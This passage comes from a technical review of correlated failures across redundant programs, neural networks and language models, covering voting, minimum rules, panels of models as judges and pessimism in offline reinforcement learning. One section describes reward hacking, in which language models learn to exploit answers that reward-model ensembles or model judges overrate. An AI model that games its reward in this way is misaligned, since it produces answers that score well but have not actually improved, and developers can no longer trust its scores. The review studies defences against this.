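Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program. Voting could not correct the geometry mistake when at least two of the three programs had made it.

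Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much wider range of tasks. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three kinds of prompt and five samples per combination. They kept only the solutions that passed three basic tests. They then grouped these solutions in threes and fives, took a majority vote on every test, and compared the improvement from voting with the improvement the same solutions would have shown if they had failed independently.

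Single solutions were fully correct 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three solutions and 91% with five. Voting delivered 43% of the expected gain with three solutions and 44% with five, so adding two more solutions barely raised that share. The table shows how the share for groups of three depends on what the solutions have in common.

| What varies | All the same | At least two different |
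|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most. Varying the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the expected gain with three solutions and 69% with five.

Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this if edge cases are the hard inputs. This is a problem for safety systems, which need their backups most in unusual situations.

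Different patterns of failure could also conceal a shared weakness. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different ways. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of the programs contained the same mistake: they used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. A designer who judged diversity from a small set of tests might think these programs differ much more than they do.

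Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested pairs of programs that fail only if both programs do, which is closer to the minimum rule than a vote is. They compared programs written by 14 language models with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before such models were common. The study used only three tasks, all short mathematical puzzles. The researchers measured the improvement from pairing as a single program's failure rate divided by the pair's. If each program fails on one in 100,000 inputs and the failures are independent, the pair should fail 100,000 times less often than a single program.

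On a task about the divisors of factorials, at that failure rate, pairing two human programs gave a 212-fold improvement and pairing two AI programs gave 119-fold. Pairing a human program with an AI program gave 407-fold, still far below what independent programs would achieve. On another task, some human–AI pairs did better than independent programs would, a rare case of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. The largest improvements can be misleading. One of 2.9 million-fold came from pairing human programs with those of weaker models, and Almeida and colleagues call it deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

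They also tried raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. On two of the tasks, this made pairs of AI-written programs more diverse, but fewer of the programs worked at all. The higher temperature made no difference to pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program. On the third task, nearly every test was hard for the AI-written programs, perhaps because they got the output format wrong, and raising the temperature barely helped.

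The three studies disagree about how much it helps to use different programming languages. Almeida and colleagues found that pairing C++ with Java improved reliability about 44,000-fold on one task, compared with about 4,800-fold for AI programs paired at random. Nogueira and colleagues found a small benefit, and in the anti-missile experiment the geometry mistake appeared in every language. Changing the language probably helps when the fault comes from the language itself, such as a number too large for a variable to hold, and does little when the fault comes from misunderstanding the problem. The programs behind the 44,000-fold figure were also so reliable that a single fault could change it greatly.

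Nogueira and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, and newer models may share fewer mistakes. But adding versions for safety can also make a system less accurate than its best version alone, because weaker versions can outvote the best one. In their results, mixed groups built from GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, the two models with the best combined record, were correct 97% of the time, while GPT-OSS alone was correct 98% of the time.

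## Shared errors in neural networks and language models

The versions in an N-version system can also be trained models that make the decisions themselves, such as three neural networks that each read the same road sign. Engineers choose a network's architecture, meaning how its layers connect, but its rules come from training on examples rather than from hand-written code. Two networks can therefore share an error because they learned from the same examples, have similar architectures, or received an input that is hard for any model.

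Shared data is the most obvious cause of shared errors. If a training set has few images of dirty 30 km/h signs, every network trained on it will probably read such signs badly.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined several other causes of shared errors, using the multiple-choice answers of 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. On the first leaderboard, sharing an architecture added about 8 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing a developer added about 7. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across different developers and architectures. A plausible reason is that the questions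 good models still get wrong tend to be misleading.

A majority vote fails when most models give the same wrong answer, but the minimum rule can fail even when the models disagree. If the speed limit is 35 mph and two models read it as 45 and 85, the lower reading is still too high. If they read it as 25 and 85, both are wrong, but the lower reading errs on the safe side. Most studies of shared errors count wrong answers without recording whether they were too high or too low, so they provide only indirect evidence about the minimum rule.

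*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and all 15 got the same five wrong. For two of these, the correct answer was an option like "both" or "none". A third depended on a document that was missing from the prompt, a fourth was ambiguous, and the fifth concerned a point on which legal doctrine is divided. Adding a sixteenth model would not have helped with the missing document, just as adding a second camera does not help when a tree hides a sign from both.

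### A model of shared difficulty

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe shared difficulty with a simple formula, much in the spirit of Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs. Each model answers a yes-or-no question, and its score on that question is

Z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ

U measures how easy the question is and is the same for every model, while ξ is specific to each model. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A model answers wrongly when its Z falls below a threshold set so that the model's overall error rate is ε. A larger ρ makes the models' errors depend more on the question and less on the model.

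Adding models does not bring the error rate down to zero. Even with the best possible rule for combining the answers, it approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.4, the floor is about 9%. That is the share of questions so hard that each model is more likely to be wrong than right, so extra votes do not help with them.

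Unlike a vote, the minimum rule misses a hazard only if every model does. With the same numbers, ten models are all wrong on about 0.4% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on only one question in ten million. Shared errors therefore make the rule much worse at preventing misses, though it can still miss far fewer hazards than a vote. But at least one of the ten models is wrong on about 67% of questions, and when there is no hazard, one wrong answer is enough to cause a false alarm.

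### Three networks reading traffic signs

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* tested these ideas on photographs of German road signs. The researchers trained three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, separately on the same images. They graded every possible misreading as harmless (0 points), minor (1) or severe (10). They used half of the 12,630 test images to score each network's errors and the other half to compare ways of combining the networks.

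In *soft voting*, each network gives a probability for every sign, and the system adds up the probabilities for each sign and picks the one with the highest total. The severity-weighted version multiplies each network's probabilities by a weight, which is larger for networks whose errors lose fewer points. EfficientNetB0 received 57% of the weight, VGG16 30% and AlexNet 13%.

The researchers also attacked the networks by changing the images' pixels very slightly in a direction calculated to cause errors. The table shows results for normal images and for PGD, the stronger of their two attacks, which makes the change in ten small steps. The attack columns use a fresh random half of the test images and the smaller of two attack strengths.

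| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Accuracy under attack | Severe errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.2% | 45 | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.4% | 20 | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.1% | 17 | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 17 | 61.7% | 338 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.3% | 14 | 61.9% | 66 |
| Soft vote, severity weights | 98.4% | 11 | 62.2% | 48 |

On about 6,300 normal images, the best network alone and majority voting each made 17 severe errors, while severity-weighted soft voting made 11, only six fewer. On the fresh half, before any attack, the best network and majority voting each made 16 and severity-weighted soft voting made 14, so its true benefit is probably smaller than the first result suggests.

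A weaker attack, FGSM, which changes the image in a single step, had little effect. At the smaller attack strength, EfficientNetB0 made 22 severe errors, while majority voting and severity-weighted soft voting made 15 each. Under PGD, majority voting made nearly three times as many severe errors as the best network, likely because the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest network, when all three disagreed. Such disagreements are rare on clear images but should be common under a strong attack.

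The comparison with the best network under attack may also be unfair. The study also tried a weighted vote on the networks' final answers. A network with more than half the weight always decides such a vote, and on the fresh clean images the vote's results matched EfficientNetB0's exactly. Under PGD, however, the vote made 62 severe errors, while EfficientNetB0 alone made 118. The single networks and the combined systems may therefore have been tested on different altered images.

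The study did not test the minimum rule, and its severity table does not distinguish readings that are too high from readings that are too low. Reading a 60 km/h sign as 120 counts as severe, and so does reading a 120 sign as 60. That may be reasonable on a motorway, where a car travelling at half the speed of the traffic endangers others. The totals do not show how many of the 17 severe errors were readings that were too high, the only errors the minimum rule could have prevented. The rule could also have added readings that were too low, since AlexNet could have lowered the limit whenever it misread a sign. The rule does not apply to many of the 43 sign types, such as stop signs and bend warnings, because they have no order from low to high.

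### Several detectors looking for the same objects

The minimum rule suits object detection better than sign reading, since missing a pedestrian is usually worse than imagining one. Object detection is harder to score, however, because a detector can get some objects in an image right and others wrong. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures that count objects instead of whole images. *Coverage* is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and *certainty* is the share that all of them get right. Both count imaginary objects as well as real ones, so a detector that correctly reports nothing can make up for another's false detection.

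The accuracy of any reasonable voting rule lies between the certainty and the coverage. It cannot exceed the coverage because voting cannot correct an error that every detector makes, and it cannot fall below the certainty because the rule accepts any correct answer on which all the detectors agree. The gap between these limits is the most that the choice of rule can change accuracy.

Nagao and Machida tried the measures on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. One detector got 80.6% of objects right. With five detectors of different designs, coverage rose to 95.6% and certainty fell to 62.8%. The later detectors added less than the second, which cut shared errors from 19.4% to 9.6%, while the next three together cut them only to 4.4%. Running one detector on images from five cameras mounted side by side raised coverage to only 90.3%.

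Their published figures also show how far pairs of detectors are from making independent errors. Coverage and certainty together determine the sum of the two error rates. For a given sum, independent errors coincide most often when the two rates are equal, so the last column uses equal rates to give an upper limit on how often independent errors would coincide.

| Pair of detectors | Errors both make | Most that independence would allow |
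|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% |

The YOLO detectors are successive versions of one design, and they share about four times as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. FCOS and SSD, which differ more, share less than twice as many. A designer who can use only two detectors therefore gets much more protection from FCOS and SSD than from the YOLO detectors, even though SSD has the lowest score of the detectors that Nagao and Machida tested individually.

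They also compared three voting rules, under which the system reported an object if any detector detected it, if at least half did, or only if all did. The first is the minimum rule applied to detection. With five detectors of different designs, these rules scored 0.563, 0.559 and 0.410 on mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, rewarding the detection of real objects and penalising imaginary ones. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588, slightly better than the minimum rule with all five. But mean average precision doesn't account for a missed pedestrian being far worse than an imaginary one, so it is a poor guide to which system is safer.

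### How many votes a panel is worth

The effect of correlation on a panel of models can be expressed as an *effective number of votes*. Suppose k models each give an estimate whose error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally precise:

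n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel of k models is worth k votes if the correlation ρ is 0 and one vote if ρ is 1. As k grows, the number of votes the panel is worth, n, approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.2, for example, no panel is worth more than five votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read two sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

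9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

A panel of unlimited size with the same correlation would be worth 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. If the nine models had voted independently with the same individual error rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. This estimate accounts for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item. On two similar tests, the majority vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points below the best model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, so the panel was equivalent to only 1.94 independent votes.

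Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be for independent models. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with about 99.98% expected under independence. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer, so disagreement could not have revealed the error. Some of these apparent errors may be due to the answer key, because people often disagreed about the items too. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

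The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to the minimum rule, which depends on how often all the models fail on the same item. The nine models were wrong 32.5% of the time on average. If their failures had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on about one item in 25,000. Treating the panel as 2.18 independent models gives an estimate of 8.6% (0.325 to the power of 2.18). All nine were actually wrong on 5.1% of items.

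Kohli's results therefore look quite different when one correct model is enough. The table shows them alongside those of Manrique and colleagues, whose 15 models varied much more in ability.

| Panel | Best model wrong | Majority wrong | All wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges | 28.2% | 28.0% | 5.1% | 71.0% |
| Fifteen models on Colombian law | 9.5% | 15.7% | 1.6% | 68.9% |

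In the legal test, the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was much less accurate than the best model.

The minimum rule does not have to identify the correct answer if that answer is also the cautious one. Suppose a panel had to decide whether there was a hazard, and its errors followed the same pattern whether or not one was present. Under the minimum rule, the nine judges would miss 5.1% of hazards, compared with 28.0% under a majority vote, but they would raise a false alarm in 71% of safe situations. The legal panel would miss 1.6% and raise a false alarm in 69%. Few systems would be practical with that many false alarms, so a designer would probably use fewer models or require two warnings instead of one. The comparison is only an illustration, because neither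 test had a cautious answer, and saying that one sentence implies another is no safer than saying that it does not.

### When every model is wrong

A system that can only choose among its models' answers is wrong whenever all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the rate at which this happens β and points out that no vote or router (a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly) can be right more than 1 − β of the time.

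Chen measured β on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 mathematics problems, the best single model scored 83.6%. Every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, so the ceiling was 94.8%. With so few shared failures, the true rate of shared failure could be from about 3% to 8%. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five.

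Results differed on graduate-level science questions. With multiple-choice answers, at least one of 52 models got each of the 130 questions right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked the models to write their own answers. All the models failed the same 10 questions, or 12.7% of the 79.

Luck must be part of the explanation. If 52 models all guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million, so a very low β does not prove that any model knows the answer. Similarly, a detector that goes off at random will sometimes do so when there is a real hazard, so it reduces the number of misses under the minimum rule. Designers who judge a set of signals only by how rarely all of them miss a hazard will therefore tend to favour signals that give frequent false alarms.

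Designers often use the average correlation between pairs of models to judge whether combining them will help. Chen shows that this average doesn't determine β. The following example, with invented figures, lists which of three signals give too high a limit on each of four equally common types of road in each of two cities.

| Type of road | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
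| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cities, each signal is wrong on half of the roads. Each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as expected for independent errors, so the correlation between any two signals' errors is zero. But the lowest of the three limits is too high on a quarter of the roads in the first city and on none in the second.

Real pools of models are more like the first city. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations in the mathematics test, of the same kind that Turkmen and colleagues use, predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half of the actual 5.2%. The shortfall disappeared with two models and grew steadily with the size of the pool. Chen attributes it to a small group of problems on which every model fails together. If a fraction π of inputs is like this and m models otherwise err independently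 with probability a, then

β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

As in the beta-factor formula for hardware, adding models cannot bring the rate below the shared part, π.

If a cautious direction exists and one correct warning is enough, the minimum rule's miss rate is exactly β, the rate at which every signal misses a real hazard. For routers, β only limits how well they can perform, and they fall well short of that limit. Chen built four routers for a smaller pool of 15 models, and the best one captured only 9% of the possible improvement over the best single model, because the wording of a question reveals little about which model will get it right. The minimum rule doesn't need to predict which signal is right, but it can't be applied to the mathematics test, where an answer of 7 is no more cautious than an answer of 9.

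The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to the rule, because one favourable decision is enough to change the outcome. Each of several firms uses a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the figure reflects shared judgements in general, not only shared errors. But it does show that 20 rankings can add little to one when the models rank applicants similarly.

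### Choosing models that fail on different inputs

For two models, the rule's miss rate depends on just three numbers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that check whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

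p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If a warning from either model is enough to stop a false claim, this is the rate at which false claims get through.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. Using a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its written answer, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the rate at which both models in a pair accepted a false claim fell only slightly, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for pairs from the same family.

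By the formula, if two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 2.0%. A designer who replaces an accurate model with a weaker one from another company only for diversity may therefore increase the share of false claims that both models accept.

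Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They asked models about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error. An operator could test two sign readers the same way, by asking each whether the limit is above 50 km/h and then whether it is 50 or below. The method misses consistent errors, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. Finding no shared errors this way is therefore only weak evidence that two models fail separately.

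The company that made a model is a poor guide to whether its errors will differ from another model's. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide in the models' writing. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together rather than separately, since responses with similar patterns compress well together. To remove the effect of length and of which characters appear, they repeated the measurement with each response's bytes in random order and kept only the part of the original result that the shuffled responses did not explain.

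Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models with less similar writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks they tested, although the relationship was modest. After they controlled for writing similarity, differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors. They then took majority votes among groups of five models chosen for their diversity. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random.

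That result is encouraging for voting but less informative about the minimum rule. Tieman and Markou's main test of the groups measured how often all five models gave the same wrong answer when all five were wrong. A group can improve on this test by giving more varied wrong answers, which makes its errors easier to notice but does not make any of the models right.

### Taking the lowest of several reward scores

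Researchers have used the minimum rule in training language models. A *reward model* scores a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers train it on human comparisons between answers, then train the language model to get high scores. The reward model overrates some answers, and the language model learns to produce them, so its scores keep rising after its answers have stopped improving. This is called *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*.

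One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. An answer can then get an undeserved high score only if every reward model overrates it. Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using small language models and a larger reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They compared the lowest score with a single reward model's score, the average score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

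When the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the two cautious methods almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the results by up to 70%. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

Later in 2023, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, showed the limits of this approach. Groups of reward models did better than single ones, and better still when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Groups that differed only in the final stage of training shared more errors. Taking the lowest score can help only if at least one reward model avoids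 the error, and even separately pretrained reward models overrated some of the same features, such as answers set out as lists. The language model learned to exploit these shared errors.

According to Gorbett and colleagues, Afrin and Shihab showed in 2026 that averaging does not remove an error common to all the evaluators, and that such an error cannot be detected from their scores. Developers now often use language models as judges to supply the reward in training, so the shared errors in Kohli's panel are directly relevant. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, but nobody had selected those items to fool them. Training rewards a language model for finding answers that the judges overrate, so such answers can become much more common than an ordinary test of the judges would suggest.

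## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

A problem similar to the overoptimisation of reward models occurs in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a program learns how to act from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions out. The program estimates each action's value and picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions it has overestimated. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means using low estimates for actions where data are scarce.

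### Learning from a fixed dataset

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this does not suit clinical trials or online education, because accurate simulators of people are hard to build and a program that experiments on real patients or students can harm them while it is still learning. An offline program instead learns from logs of normal operation, such as hospital records or recordings of human drivers.

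A program that learns by trying actions can correct its overestimates, because it lowers its estimate for an action when the reward is smaller than predicted. An offline program can't try the action, so it never receives the reward that would correct the estimate.

Choosing the highest estimate also selects for error. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the average recorded reward for each has a random error of the same typical size. The highest of the ten averages will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average, just as the lowest will be too low by the same amount when an agent takes the minimum. If some actions have far fewer records than others, their averages vary more, so one of them often has the highest average. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this "spurious correlation" because the choice of action and the error in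 its estimate depend on the same data.

Collecting more data about one action does not correct a poor estimate of another. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions, worth 1 and 0 on average, where each recorded reward has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset contains one record of the worthless action, and the rest are of the good one. A program that picks the action with the higher average recorded reward chooses the worthless one at least 7.5% of the time, however large the dataset. With a very large dataset the rate is about 16%, which is the chance that the single record exceeds 1.

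### Two actions with unequal data

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Action A has 10,000 records with an average reward of 0.60, and action B has two records with an average reward of 0.95. A program that picks the action with the highest average chooses B.

A *lower confidence bound* is an estimate minus a margin for uncertainty, so that the true value is probably higher. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a suitable margin for rewards between 0 and 1. With K actions and n records of the action in question, the margin is

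b = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

The probability that every average is within its margin of the true value is then at least 1 − δ. The table uses δ = 5%.

| Action | Records | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.585 | 0.615 |
| B | 2 | 0.95 | 1.047 | −0.097 | 1.997 |

The choice switches to A, because A has the higher lower bound. At this level of confidence, B's two records don't rule out any of its possible values between 0 and 1. If B's average stayed at 0.95, 17 records would be enough to raise its lower bound above A's.

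A program that can experiment often does the opposite and picks the action with the highest upper bound, which here is B. If B turns out to be bad, the program gets one poor result but learns something from it. Jin and colleagues point out that the offline penalty is the same margin, subtracted from the estimate instead of added to it.

B may really be the better action, of course. The pessimistic program gives up that chance and will never find out.

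### What the guarantee covers

The case for pessimism rests on a short proof, which Chen and colleagues set out for this kind of one-step choice. Suppose that every average is within its margin of the true value. Then three things follow:

1. The true value of the best action is at most its average plus its margin, which is its lower bound plus twice its margin.
2. The lower bound of the best action is no higher than that of the chosen action, because the program chose the highest lower bound.
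3. The lower bound of the chosen action is no higher than its true value.

Putting these together gives

value of best action − value of chosen action ≤ 2 × margin of best action

The result does not depend on the margins of the other actions. A badly recorded action can have a very high average, but the program compares only its lower bound, which is below its true value. Adding more bad actions also does little harm, because K appears inside a logarithm. Going from two actions to 1,000 widens each margin by only about 56%.

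If A is the better action, the formula limits the loss to 0.03, though the actual loss is zero because the program chose A. If B is better, the formula gives a limit of 2.09, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1. A's lower bound of 0.585 then gives a better limit of 0.415, which is still large.

So the guarantee is weaker when the data contain fewer records of the best action. Chen and colleagues measure this coverage by dividing 1 by the share of records in which someone took the best action. The result is 2 if the share is half and 100 if it is 1%, and the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to it. If nobody took the best action, the result is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

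This is still a much weaker requirement than covering everything that any *policy* (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) might do. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of Go, where some policy can reach almost any combination of position and move, so a dataset covering them all would be enormous.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Most tasks involve a series of decisions, and a mistake in valuing a late decision affects the earlier ones. *Value iteration* handles this by working backwards from the last step. Jin and colleagues add a penalty at each step:

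Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average V(next state) − Γ(s, a)

V(s) = the highest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here, s is the current state, r is the estimated reward, and V is the estimated total reward from a state onwards. The algorithm estimates the average over next states from the data. The penalty Γ must be large enough that, with high probability, the estimate without it is off by at most Γ for every state and action. The algorithm also keeps Q within the range of possible rewards.

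An invented example shows how the penalty carries back to earlier actions. A robot can turn left or right. Both turns are common in the data, so each has a penalty of only 0.02. After turning left, the robot has one available action, with an estimated value of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.05. After turning right, it also has one available action, with an estimated value of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.70, because that action hardly appears in the data.

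Left: 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.53

Right: 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.18

The robot turns left because the data cover too little of what happens after a right turn, even though they cover the right turn itself well.

The guarantee has the same form as before. The loss is at most twice the total penalty expected along the best policy's path, which is 0.14 if turning left is best. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better from the same data when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features.

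The theory allows different penalties, but one that is larger than necessary makes the program too cautious. A Hoeffding-style penalty depends only on the number of records and the full range of possible results. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls it "overly pessimistic" and favours a penalty based on how much results actually vary. If total reward can range from 0 to 100 but has a standard deviation of only 5 after a certain action, the main part of the penalty should reflect the 5. Chen and colleagues show that a method using this kind of penalty needs close to the smallest possible number of records.

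### Pessimism with neural networks

These formulas use the number of times each action appears in each state. A robot with continuous joint angles may never be in exactly the same state twice, so practical methods estimate values with neural networks and need another way to detect scarce data.

The simplest approach is to train two value networks and use the lower output. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general formula:

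mean − β × spread

With two networks, the spread (the standard deviation of their outputs) is half the difference between the outputs. If the outputs are 10 and 6, the mean is 8 and the spread is 2, so with a β of 1 the lower bound is 6, the smaller of the two outputs. During training, Zhang and colleagues use this bound to replace each action the policy proposes with a nearby one whose lower bound is higher.

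SAC-N, which An and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes the minimum output of N networks, where N is often between 10 and 50. The minimum falls further below the mean as N grows (to about 2.25 standard deviations for fifty normally distributed outputs), so a larger ensemble is also more pessimistic. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean instead lets a designer set the ensemble's size and its pessimism separately.

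*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, does not need an ensemble. It adds a term to the training objective that lowers the network's values for actions outside the data and raises its values for recorded actions. A weight sets the term's strength. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, instead avoids the problem by learning values only from actions in the data.

Researchers have compared these methods mainly on D4RL, a set of benchmark datasets from 2020. Many of its tasks involve making a simulated robot run or hop. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The table gives older results that *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) compiled from published reports. The last column gives scores on one dataset, which records a one-legged robot hopping moderately well.

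| Method | How it limits overestimates | Average over nine datasets | Hopper, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copies the recorded actions | 50.4 | 53.5 |
| CQL | Lowers values outside the data | 78.3 | 59.1 |
| IQL | Learns only from recorded actions | 81.6 | 67.5 |
| SAC-N | Minimum over an ensemble | 83.5 | 40.8 |
| EDAC | Minimum over a more diverse ensemble | 92.9 | 101.7 |

All four pessimistic methods did far better on average than copying the data. But SAC-N scored lower than copying on the hopper dataset, so the minimum over a large ensemble is not reliable on every task. EDAC, from the same 2021 paper, adds a training term that makes the networks respond differently to changes in the action. It averaged 9.4 points more than SAC-N, which fits the evidence from N-version systems that diversity matters as well as the number of versions.

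### Why the networks agree too much

Value networks learn partly from their own predictions. The training target for a recorded action is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the action the policy would take next. That next action may not be in the data, so part of the target is a guess.

In many ensembles, all the members are trained on the same target. Suppose three networks estimate the value of an unrecorded next action at 12, 14 and 16, when its true value is 5. The first action has a reward of zero, and the program uses the lowest estimate, 12, as its target for all three networks. The first action is common in the data, so every network learns to value it at 12. The spread is 1.6 for the next action but zero for the first, even though the estimate for the first is 7 too high and depends entirely on a guess about the next.

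A shared target still provides some protection, because it passes back 12 and not 16. If the shared target were the average, even the lowest estimate for the first action would be 14. But with a shared target, all three networks learn the same value for the first action, so any further penalty based on disagreement will not reflect the uncertainty about it. When each network has its own target, the three learn 12, 14 and 16, and the disagreement carries back to the first action.

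Separate targets solve only part of the problem, since all three guesses in the example were too high to begin with. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and then the spread of their estimates understates the error whether the targets are shared or separate.

The spread can still be a useful sign of missing data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an ensemble learned from a dataset that contained only one of two possible actions. The ensemble's spread was about ten times larger for the missing action than for the recorded one.

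### Matching the penalty to the data

A fixed penalty can be too strong where data are plentiful and too weak where they are scarce. Upadhyay's method, UNIQ, tries to adjust the penalty automatically. It builds on IQL, in which a setting determines whether a state's value is closer to that of the average recorded action or the best one. IQL uses the same setting in every state, while UNIQ lowers it where the ensemble's estimates disagree.

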